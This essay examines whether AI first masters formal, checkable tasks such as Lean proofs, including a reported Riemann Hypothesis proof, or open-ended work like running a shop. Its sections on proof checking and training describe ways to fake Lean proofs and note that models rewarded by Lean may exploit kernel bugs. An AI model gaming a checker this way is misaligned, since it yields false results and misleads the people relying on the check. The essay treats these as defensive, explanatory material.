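# Which AI does well first: formal, checkable tasks or open-ended operational work

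## Two kinds of task, and two senses of coming first

In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The next day the non-profit behind the proof-checking language Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. Three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), the start-up Andon Labs had disclosed that the AI manager of its San Francisco shop wrote an attendance policy for the staff and then lost track of it. The AI applied the policy only after people told it to look the policy up.

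Both cases involve a language model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, which is a program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a text piece by piece. Further training teaches it to answer questions, write code and work through problems. A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as an email account or a payment card, and let it work through many steps, each starting from the result of the one before. Researchers compare models and agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a fixed scoring method.

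Proving a theorem and managing a shop differ in how anyone can tell whether the work is right, and for AI this matters more than the difference in subject.

A formal domain is one where a program can decide whether an answer is correct. Chess and Go qualify because their rules determine who has won. Mathematics qualifies when proofs are written in a language such as Lean, because a computer can then check that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Adam Marblestone, who sits on the board of the organisation that develops Lean, argued in Asterisk that this makes mathematics unusual, because it is nearly as expressive as ordinary language, yet any given proof is either right or wrong, just as a finished game of Go is either won or lost.

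Open-ended operational work means running something over time, such as a shop or a support desk, with vague goals and changing conditions. There is no answer key, so no program can check whether a shop was run correctly for a year.

### A lemma and a shop

Someone might give an AI system the instruction "prove this lemma in Lean" or "run this shop for a year". A lemma is a small result that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger one.

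| | Prove this lemma in Lean | Run this shop for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of goal | One exact statement | A profit, plus many expectations that nobody wrote down |
| Completeness of information | The definitions and earlier results are all in the files | Customers' tastes and rivals' plans stay hidden |
| Length of feedback | Usually seconds | Days for a sale, months for a new employee, a year for the profit |
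| Attempts allowed | As many as the computing budget covers | One |
| Reversibility | Delete the failed attempt | A signed contract or a dismissal stands |
| Dependence on other people | None | Customers, suppliers, staff, a landlord |

Some of these rows need qualifying. Andon Labs' instruction to its agent, to open a store and make a profit, is less exact than it sounds because it doesn't specify a deadline or the means. A manager can raise this quarter's profit by letting the shelves run empty, and an owner who complains will be relying on a requirement that wasn't in the instruction. The lemma has a smaller gap of the same kind. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of the file, but not that this claim is the one the mathematician had in mind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out this limit when reporting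 Alpöge's announcement.

How many attempts an AI gets at a task depends mostly on money and time. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the terms for the San Francisco shop: a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, $100,000 to start with, a corporate card and two human employees. A one-year trial of one such shop takes a full year and $90,000 in rent alone. A theorem-proving system can discard thousands of failed attempts overnight without affecting anyone outside the computer.

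Slow feedback is also harder to interpret. When Lean rejects a proof, it reports an error at a particular step, but a shop manager whose takings fall in March may never find out whether the cause was the prices, the weather or roadworks outside.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task checkable in a way that helps train AI. People agree on what a good solution is. A checker can judge a solution within seconds. It can judge many solutions at once. Its verdicts closely match the solutions' real quality. And it can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. A Lean proof has the first four properties but not the last. The shop is nearly the opposite, because profit ranks shops clearly but is known only late, for one shop at a time, and depends heavily on luck.

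Wei's list covers roughly half of the table, the half about judging whether the work is good. Missing information, irreversible steps and other people create problems while the work is still going on. A theorem prover's failed attempts waste only electricity, but an agent that pays the wrong supplier has spent the money before anyone grades its performance. These problems would remain even with a perfect way to score shops at the end of the year.

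How hard a task is to do is separate from how hard it is to check. Wei's basic examples are sudoku and crosswords, which can take a person a long time to solve but almost no time to check. The Riemann Hypothesis is an extreme case. It went unproved for more than a century and a half, but a program can check a proof of it written in Lean. Almost anybody can reorder candles when the shelf is low, but it is not easy to judge whether a shop ordered the right candles all year.

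### Where other work falls

Most work falls between proving a lemma and running a shop, so the two kinds of task are the ends of a scale. A single profession can include tasks from much of that scale.

Coding is often close to the formal end. Wei notes that reading somebody else's program to see whether it is correct is tedious, but a set of test cases with ample coverage can check any proposed solution quickly. Writing a small function with good tests therefore resembles proving a lemma. Some programming is fully formal. Marblestone describes how Amazon Web Services uses Lean to prove that the access rules in one of its permission systems meet certain security properties. Other programming, such as maintaining a company's software for a decade, has more in common with the shop. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and they reveal little about whether a colleague will understand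 the code in three years or whether the customer wanted the feature.

Customer support falls around the middle. A conversation lasts minutes and a busy desk handles thousands, so feedback comes sooner and more often than in shopkeeping. A program can check parts of the result, such as whether a refund went to the right account and followed the company's rules, but it cannot easily check whether the explanation was honest or whether the customer was satisfied or just gave up. Customers also have their own interests, and may leave out an important fact or invent one.

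Scientific research spans the widest range, from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. A proof or a calculation inside a research project may be fully checkable. A hypothesis about the world can be far easier to propose than to test. Wei's example is a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes one sentence to state but years to verify in a general population. Choosing what to study is even harder to check, and Lean can't test whether a theorem is interesting. Marblestone observes that even in mathematics, machines that prove given theorems stop short of generating new ones worth proving, which calls for something closer to taste.

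People can change a task's place on the scale by building a checker for it. A competition problem becomes trivial to grade once somebody has prepared the answer key, and so does a coding exercise once somebody has written the tests. Wei calls this front-loading the research. It works less well where no amount of preparation produces a key. Wei gives the example of asking for the name of a Dutch footballer. A list of famous players helps, but an obscure name still takes some work to check.

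### What a system can do, what it does reliably, and what people let it do

Discussions of AI progress often run together three questions that have different answers.

Capability means that a system can do a task at least sometimes, so one success is enough to show it, even after many failures. Reliability means that the system does the task consistently under varied conditions, and that its failures are predictable and do limited damage. Entrustment means that people give the system authority to act without a person approving each action.

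Capability and reliability can differ widely. Suppose a model proves a certain lemma on one attempt in twenty. If the attempts are independent and Lean rejects the failures, a hundred attempts yield at least one valid proof with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. (Independence is a generous assumption, since a model that lacks the key idea may fail all hundred times for the same reason.) By contrast, an agent that gets 99 of every 100 shop decisions right has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of making a hundred decisions without a mistake. *On Running a Real Business*, a post generated by Luna, the agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, reports dozens of decisions a day on prices, stock orders, staff schedules and the like, so a hundred decisions is only a few days' work. Most of the agent's errors might be trivial, and a human manager makes errors too, but the shop has no equivalent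 of Lean to reject bad decisions before they take effect.

Entrustment is different because it depends on what the people around a system let it do. The same model, with the same skill, can draft orders for a manager to sign or place them itself. According to the agent's post, in one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art consignment deals and changes to employees' schedules, all without a human approving them first. People can also grant authority over some matters and withhold it over others. Andon Labs, for example, formally employs the shop's staff on guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgement alone.

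People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Observer that he was "quite sure that A.I. will have the capabilities to be managers". Taken literally, that is a forecast about capability, but a business owner could easily hear it as a promise of reliability and hire an AI manager. The next owner would then see that hiring as evidence that AI managers work.

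### The claim in two parts

"Which comes first" can therefore mean which kind of task AI does well first or which kind it gets authority over first. The claim under examination includes a separate answer to each question.

The competence claim is that AI systems match skilled people in formal domains before they do in open-ended operational work. Marblestone made an early version of this claim in a footnote, writing that mathematics is a special case because it can be verified automatically, and so can "likely be advanced sooner than open-ended general reasoning". Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at tasks that are easy to verify.

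The entrustment claim is that organisations put AI systems in charge of open-ended roles before the systems perform those roles reliably. The claim is about the order of handover and reliable performance within the same line of work, so it involves no comparison with mathematics.

Either claim could be true without the other. AI might master proofs decades before it can run shops, and cautious firms might keep a person approving every order, in which case only the competence claim would hold. Or AI might improve at both at the same pace, while firms under pressure to cut costs hand over their shops too early. Competence depends on how models learn, and entrustment depends on what an organisation expects to gain and who bears the consequences of mistakes. Entrustment is hardly an issue in formal domains. Marblestone points out that mathematicians who share a proof checker do not have to trust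 one another, or even fully understand one another's work, and the same goes for a machine that submits a proof. They only have to trust the checker, but a shop has no such checker, so whoever hands it over has to trust the agent.

The competence claim would be in doubt if agents ran shops or support desks over long periods as well as competent managers do, but still could not solve formal problems that skilled mathematicians can. It would be much less interesting if skill acquired on proofs carried over to shopkeeping so quickly that the lead on formal tasks lasted only a few months. That lead might also partly reflect what gets measured. Wei notes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years consist of tasks that are easy to verify, and that others would struggle to become popular. If researchers mostly measure what is easy to check, they will mostly see progress there,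 and AI may have shopkeeping skill that no one has measured. Evidence for the competence claim therefore has to include real attempts to measure open-ended work.

The strongest evidence against the entrustment claim would be organisations that widen an agent's authority only after it has built up a good record in the same role, with a person approving consequential actions until then. Evidence that humans make the real decisions in most "AI-run" roles would also count against it. The claim does not imply that handing over early is a mistake. A firm may sensibly accept an unreliable agent where errors do little harm and are easy to undo, though whether firms choose their cases that carefully is a separate question. Andon Labs' own shop is weak evidence on this point because the founders put an agent in charge to see where it fails. The behaviour of organisations that simply want the work done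 matters more.

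## How Lean checks a proof, and what the check leaves open

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of spheres is denser than the way a grocer stacks oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales wanted more certainty, so he started a project to check the proof by machine, which ran from 2003 to 2014. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* presents Lean as a continuation of that idea. Leonardo de Moura released Lean in 2015, after a decade of work, begun at Microsoft, on automatic solvers for logic problems. Mathematicians soon adopted it and started Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean. By July 2026 Mathlib held 283,067 theorems, according to Adam Mickiewicz University's course notes,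 *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. A new proof can cite any of them without proving it again.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In many programming languages, every value has a type. The value 3 is a number, "candle" is a piece of text, and a function that counts letters takes text and returns a number. If a programmer passes that function a number, the program will not run. Lean uses the same mechanism for mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is a term (a piece of code) of that type. A term for "p and q" is a pair consisting of a proof of p and a proof of q. A term for "if p, then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. As long as Lean's rules are consistent, a false statement is a type that no term has, so nobody can prove it.

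Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from the *Lean (proof assistant)* page of Kris Yotam's wiki. The theorem states that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

```
theorem swap_halves (p q : Prop) :
    (p ∧ q) → (q ∧ p) :=
  fun both => ⟨both.right, both.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and lets p and q stand for any propositions. The second line is the statement, which is also the proof's type. The third line is the proof, a function that takes a proof of "p and q", named "both", and returns its two halves in the opposite order.

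The kernel, the small program at Lean's core that accepts or rejects proofs, works out the type of the third line, starting with its innermost parts. Since both.right proves q and both.left proves p, pairing them in that order proves "q and p". The function therefore turns a proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". That matches the second line, so the kernel accepts the proof.

Now suppose the author forgets to swap the halves.

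```
theorem swap_halves (p q : Prop) :
    (p ∧ q) → (q ∧ p) :=
  fun both => ⟨both.left, both.right⟩
```

Lean rejects this version and reports that both.left has type p in a place that requires type q. A human referee would see what the author meant and overlook the mistake.

People rarely write long proofs as bare terms. They write tactics, which are commands such as "split the goal into two parts", and a much larger program, the elaborator, translates the tactics into a term. One automated tactic, grind, can prove the swap theorem by itself. The kernel receives only the finished term, so its check is the same whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced the proof.

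The same rules cover statements about infinitely many objects. The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every input where this function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, except for the "trivial" zeros at the negative even integers. Computing zeros one at a time could refute this but never prove it. A proof in Lean would again be a function. Given any complex number, along with proofs that it is a zero and not a trivial one, the function would return a proof that its real part is 1/2. The kernel would verify every case by checking the function's type, without having to run it on particular zeros.

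### Why the author need not be trustworthy

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. Mathematicians normally choose which ones to read by who wrote them. Authorship matters less with Lean because the program that checks a proof, the kernel, is separate from everything that creates it. The kernel is a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the Adam Mickiewicz notes. As long as it works, bugs in the language model, the search program or the elaborator can at worst produce a term that it rejects.

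That deals with careless authors, but dishonest ones are harder to guard against. In December 2025 Jason Rute (2025) warned in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, that Lean had no clear notion of correctness for adversarial situations, such as a proof from a crank or an AI. Another participant, Niels Voss, listed known tricks. In 2023 Jannis Limperg had used metaprogramming, which is Lean code that changes how Lean processes other code, to build a "proof" of a plain falsehood, and the trick did not show up in Lean's own list of assumptions. A debugging option could turn off the kernel's check. In 2025 Wang Jingting noticed that some published proofs by an AI system, DeepSeek-Prover V2, were worthless because they relied on a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a failed search command could mark a goal as finished without warning.

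All of these tricks bypassed the kernel, so the defence is to check the proof separately from its author's files. After compiling the files, Lean can export the definitions, statements and proof terms as plain data. Nothing in the export runs, so any malicious code stays behind in the source files. Other people can then check the export on their own machines, using checkers they wrote themselves in other programming languages. According to Hindustan Times, having several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

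The proof must also be of the advertised theorem and not an easier one, which a tool named comparator can check. A trusted person writes a short file containing the statement, with a blank where the proof should go, and comparator tests whether the submission proves exactly that statement. In December 2025 Rute described the tool as in beta at best and didn't know whether anyone used it. Less than a year later, mathematicians were relying on it for one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

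### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Levent Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note on his website. Instead of a paper, he released 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days.

Alpöge says the work took six weeks. He started in earnest on 6 October by adapting existing methods, then tried several other approaches, including one based on the distribution of primes. The successful combination of techniques came on 15 November. A day later he and Claude had the generalised version, which covers a wider family of functions.

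Alpöge said that he steered the work by choosing its directions, while Claude proposed and developed many of the arguments, and more of them toward the end. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain of theta lifts used in the argument. Theta lifts are a technique for carrying one kind of highly symmetric function over to another. Alpöge acknowledged that he has only a limited command of some of the mathematics involved, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms. Mint (2026) reports him as saying that the work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages of output.

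Lean cannot confirm any of this history, because a proof term carries no record of who thought of it. The only account of how the work was divided comes from one man, who works for the company that sells Claude. Mint reports that he asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to make news with its stock market debut. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not specify the version of Claude. Readers can be much surer that the theorem is true than that a model found most of the proof. The second point matters more for judging what AI can do. The size of the proof and the six-week schedule do make it hard to believe that a person wrote it unaided.

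### How the Lean community certified it

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who promotes Lean, posted four questions to ask about any proof that claims to be "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean? On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib published their answers in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

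Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, named RiemannHypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same export file. Volunteers then wrote a short file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement in that file exactly.

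For the last question, the communities ran several checkers on the export, including Lean's official kernel and third-party programs written in different languages. Using several checkers protects against a coding mistake in any one of them, but not against a flaw in Lean's logic, which every faithful checker would share. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. Those proofs assume standard set theory, so anyone who still doubts the logic must also doubt the foundation of nearly all other mathematics.

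Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. HeadTopics reports that the checker con-leche accepted the full proof in about 3 minutes 15 seconds and another, nanoda, in 27 minutes 42 seconds. A third, lean4lean, passed all 175,187 files, although five passed only after he raised a limit on the number of steps. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), his run of the full export through Lean's official kernel was still running on 22 November, although the communities had already listed that kernel among the checkers that had examined the proof. None of the completed checks had rejected anything. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026).

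The certificate covers the classical hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function, but not the broader versions that number theorists have proposed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. On 25 November Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) described the proof as certified but still without a complete human explanation.

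### Whether the statement means what people think

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so it can accept a proof as valid even if that statement does not express the intended theorem, a problem known as statement fidelity.

The Adam Mickiewicz notes illustrate it with the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Someone could write a theorem named "primes_are_odd" that formally states that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true because no case can contradict it. The kernel accepts the theorem, even though it contains no information about primes. In real formalisations, the faulty condition might be the twentieth in a long statement.

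Definitions can also mislead. Mathematicians leave division by zero undefined, but Mathlib's functions have to return some value for every input, so dividing by zero gives zero and the logarithm of zero is zero. These conventions cause no contradictions, but a formula copied straight from a textbook may make an unintended claim at points where the original is undefined.

The danger is small for the Riemann Hypothesis. The statement fits on one line and was written before any proof, by people with no stake in one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, 2025) describes building the underlying theory and using it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a classical result. Faulty definitions would probably have caused trouble in that proof. In Rute's discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anyone could paste a proof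 of RiemannHypothesis into a single text box and learn whether it worked. He thought people had already scrutinised this particular statement thoroughly.

Few theorems get that much attention. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow thought it was much harder to confirm that Lean has validated an ordinary lemma in a new paper, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the lemma in the code matches the one in the text. A version of this problem soon turned up in a very prominent paper too.

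### When the code and the paper differ

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar questions, this one about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the next day, reports that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean. OpenAI also published a paper with a proof in ordinary mathematical prose.

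In a study posted online on 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen does not think this invalidates the result. He reckons the code reflects a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

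If both sides are right, the theorem is proved but the paper is unverified. The kernel checked the formal proof against the formal statement, but nobody checked the paper's prose against either. A mathematician who needs only the final theorem can rely on the code, but one who wants to borrow a lemma or a method from the paper can't be sure it is correct, because Lean would not have caught an error there. This is a serious practical defect because most mathematicians read papers. Buzzard complained at a meeting in London in October that the AI labs were doing only one part of the job.

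Alpöge avoided this mismatch by releasing the code without a paper, but readers will need to check for it in the explanations that he and others are now writing.

### Hidden assumptions and faulty kernels

Every proof starts from axioms, statements assumed without proof, and Lean lets an author add new ones. A dishonest author could declare the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing that axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Authors routinely use it in unfinished projects, but the bug behind the DeepSeek episode left such placeholders in proofs that looked complete.

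A command in Lean lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Metaprogramming has fooled that command, which is another reason to examine the export as well. An author might have an honest reason to add an axiom, such as assuming a published result that is too hard to formalise, but Rute's view was that each extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. According to unwire.hk, Sutherland found that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mathlib relies on the same three.

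The kernel is software, so it can be wrong too. A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false. Mario Carneiro found one in Lean's kernel in May 2025 while developing lean4lean, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. There may well be others. Such bugs matter more with AI, because developers train theorem-proving models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and a model may earn that reward by finding a bug. An exploit could also easily go unnoticed in seventeen million lines that no human will read.

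To pass the checks on Alpöge's proof, though, an exploit would have had to work on several programs with different code, including two whose designers had proved them sound. An error is still possible, because the proofs about con-leche and con-ron could contain mistakes and the computers that ran the programs could have faults. But the checks leave much less room for doubt than twelve referees who are 99% sure.

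### Whether anyone understands it

A valid proof may not show people why a theorem is true. Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments in his own proof. The communities that certified it said they look forward to work that explains its new ideas, and Rubinstein has circulated a draft exposition.

Mathematicians were using Lean to check proofs they did not fully understand before AI was involved. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem he had lingering doubts about. According to slides published by Lean (2026), the team, led by Johan Commelin, verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and needed only minor corrections. Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle and Lean to an assistant for finding a way through it. Scholze had written the original argument, whereas Alpöge's proof contains parts that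 its human author has not mastered.

This gap matters little for the question of which tasks AI does well, since a correct proof is correct whether or not anyone can follow it. It matters more in mathematics itself, where people read proofs to find ideas they can use elsewhere.

### Compared with judging a manager's year

These doubts are narrow because each one has a specific test. A sceptic can read the one-line statement and the definitions behind it, list the axioms, or run a different checker on the same file. The checker takes minutes, and a second person running the same program should get the same answer. Nobody has to read the seventeen million lines, and a longer proof would not lengthen the statement. Comparing the code with a paper takes more work, but neither text changes during the comparison. The exception is whether people understand the proof, which no program can test, but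 the theorem does not depend on their understanding.

An owner judging a shop manager has no such tests. Much of the evidence comes from records the manager kept, and if two experienced retailers disagree about whether she should have cut prices, no program can settle the disagreement.

Xataka compares Lean's kernel to an auditor, who doesn't need to understand a business to check whether its accounts add up. A shop owner could also use an audit to confirm that no money is missing, but it wouldn't show whether another manager would have made twice as much.

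## How cheap checking turns into skill, and how far it has gone in mathematics

Even a weak prover can be useful with a checker like Lean. Hundreds of failed attempts do little harm, because the checker identifies the one that works. Developers can also train a model on the attempts that pass, so that it fails less often on later problems. Much of AI's progress in mathematics comes from these two uses of a checker, though some well-known results didn't use an exact checker.

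### Many attempts, one checker

Let q be the probability that a single attempt at a problem succeeds, so an attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a success rate of q = 0.01. The probability that all 500 tries fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the model has about a 99.3% chance of finding a valid proof in 500 tries. On average, five of the attempts will be right, and Lean rejects the rest without anyone having to read them.

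Now replace Lean with a noisy checker that accepts every right answer but also accepts 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are right and the checker accepts them all. The other 9,900 are wrong, and it accepts 5% of those, which is 495. It has accepted 595 answers, and only 100 of them, about 17%, are right. In general, if f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts:

share of accepted answers that are right = q / (q + (1 − q)f)

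The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. Trying more often doesn't raise the share of accepted answers that are right, because it produces more right answers and more convincing wrong ones in the same proportion. For 99% of accepted answers to be right, the checker could let through only about one in 9,800 wrong answers.

If a stronger model got half of its attempts right, about 95% of the answers the same checker accepted would be right. The checker's errors therefore matter most on hard problems, where nearly every attempt is wrong. A second noisy checker would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 17% to about 80% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but two human or AI judges will often accept the same wrong answer.

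Even with Lean, repeated attempts have two limits. First, an average success rate of 1% doesn't show whether more attempts will help. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other ninety-nine also averages 1%, but 500 attempts at each problem would solve no more of them. Second, the number of attempts needed grows quickly as q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, falls. A 99% chance of solving a problem takes roughly 4.6/q attempts, which is about 460 when q is 1% but 4.6 million when q is one in a million. At some point, training the model to raise q takes less compute than making more attempts.

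### Training on the attempts that pass

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model tries tasks and receives a reward when an automatic checker accepts the result. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form, in which the reward is 1 or 0 and depends only on the final output. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce, to make accepted attempts more probable and rejected ones less so.

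One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), decides how strong each adjustment should be by comparing an attempt with the others in its group. It computes a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a lemma and Lean accepts two. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so the two accepted attempts are 0.75 above the average and the six rejected ones are 0.25 below it. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each rejected one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one.

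A success counts for more when it is rare. If Lean accepts only one of eight attempts, that attempt's advantage is +2.65. If it accepts seven, each of those has an advantage of only +0.38, and the single failure has an advantage of −2.65.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward and the average are 0, so every attempt's advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so developers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The parameters don't change, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens when all eight succeed.

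This matters a great deal for hard problems, because a group of eight fails completely 92% of the time when q is 1%, and over 99% of the time when q is 0.1%. Developers respond by choosing problems near the limit of what the model can do. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes a theorem prover trained with GRPO and Lean on only those problems that the model had solved in 2 to 16 of 32 tries.

The signal is also coarse. In that project, Lean checked only complete proofs, so a long proof with one bad step received the same reward as gibberish. The reward for a successful proof applies to all its words, including any useless detours.

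Noise does more harm in training than in selection. With the noisy checker above, about five of every six accepted answers would be wrong, and training would make all of them more likely. The model would learn to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts. Reward models, which developers train on human judgements when no exact checker exists, have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common precaution, which is to penalise the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

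### AlphaProof

In 2024 Google DeepMind used this kind of training to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), its system AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, an algorithm that had mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, compares proving in Lean to such a game. The position is the current goal and the facts proved so far, the moves are Lean's tactics, and the final score is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

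A chess program can always practice by starting a new game, but a theorem prover needs new problems, and people had written few in Lean. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the problems ranged from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, and the training set eventually held 80 million formal problems.

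Some of those translations must have been wrong, but this did little harm. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof even if the problem was mistranslated. A formal statement must match the original problem when somebody announces a theorem, but it doesn't have to when it is only used for practice.

AlphaProof kept training during the contest. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated many variations and practised on them until it found a full proof of the original. This allows progress even when every attempt at the original problem fails. Some attempts at an easier variation may succeed, and what the model learns from them can raise its chances on the next, harder one.

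AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

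### Is "verifier's law" a law?

In 2025 Wei generalized this pattern into what he called verifier's law. He wrote that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He considers a task verifiable if it meets his five conditions, including agreement on what a good solution is and a checker that can rank solutions. He predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five.

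Wei argues that a neural network learns most when developers can make many small adjustments and each one carries a lot of information. Lean doesn't rank proofs, but he points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples still gives a graded score.

Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It can search for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one, a problem that meets all five conditions. The goal is one good answer to one unsolved problem, so it doesn't matter if the system learns to solve only the problem it practises on, which would normally worry researchers.

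The claim is too strong as a literal law. For example, if a number of about 600 digits is the product of two secret primes, checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. Everyone agrees on the result, and a computer can check millions of pairs. Yet nobody has published a practical way to find the factors, and much of the world's encryption relies on that difficulty. A near miss doesn't show where to look next, so the task fails Wei's last condition, and averaging over examples doesn't help when the success rate is zero. Wei could also reply that such a problem isn't "possible to solve" in his sense, but then it is hard to say in advance which tasks the law covers.

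Experiments with ordinary tasks support the same conclusion. Agashe and colleagues trained a model to write programs in Q, a terse language used by financial firms but rare in the text models learn from. Five unit tests checked each program. Before training, the model solved none of the 136 test problems. Standard GRPO raised its success rate to 5.0%. The researchers then repeated the training with one change. They included two worked examples in half of the prompts at the start and steadily reduced that share to zero by the end. The success rate rose to 26.3%, even though the test prompts contained no examples.

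The checker was the same in both cases, so the fivefold difference came from how often the model happened to produce something worth rewarding. With standard training, the model mostly learned to write valid Q code. It did so in 89% of cases, more often than the model trained with examples, but the code seldom solved the problem. The worked examples gave the model extra information as well as a better start, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration. And with a different training algorithm, the examples lowered one small model's success rate at rearranging grids of numbers from about 9% to 2%.

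That grid task fits verifier's law poorly in another way. A program can generate unlimited problems and check the answers exactly, but no training method got either of two small models above about 9%. On another task, spelling words backwards, standard GRPO took one of these models from 4% to 51% and the other from 20% to 96%. Both models had the same problems and checker, so much of the difference came from what each model could do before training. Larger models would surely do better, but that also shows how much depends on things other than the checker.

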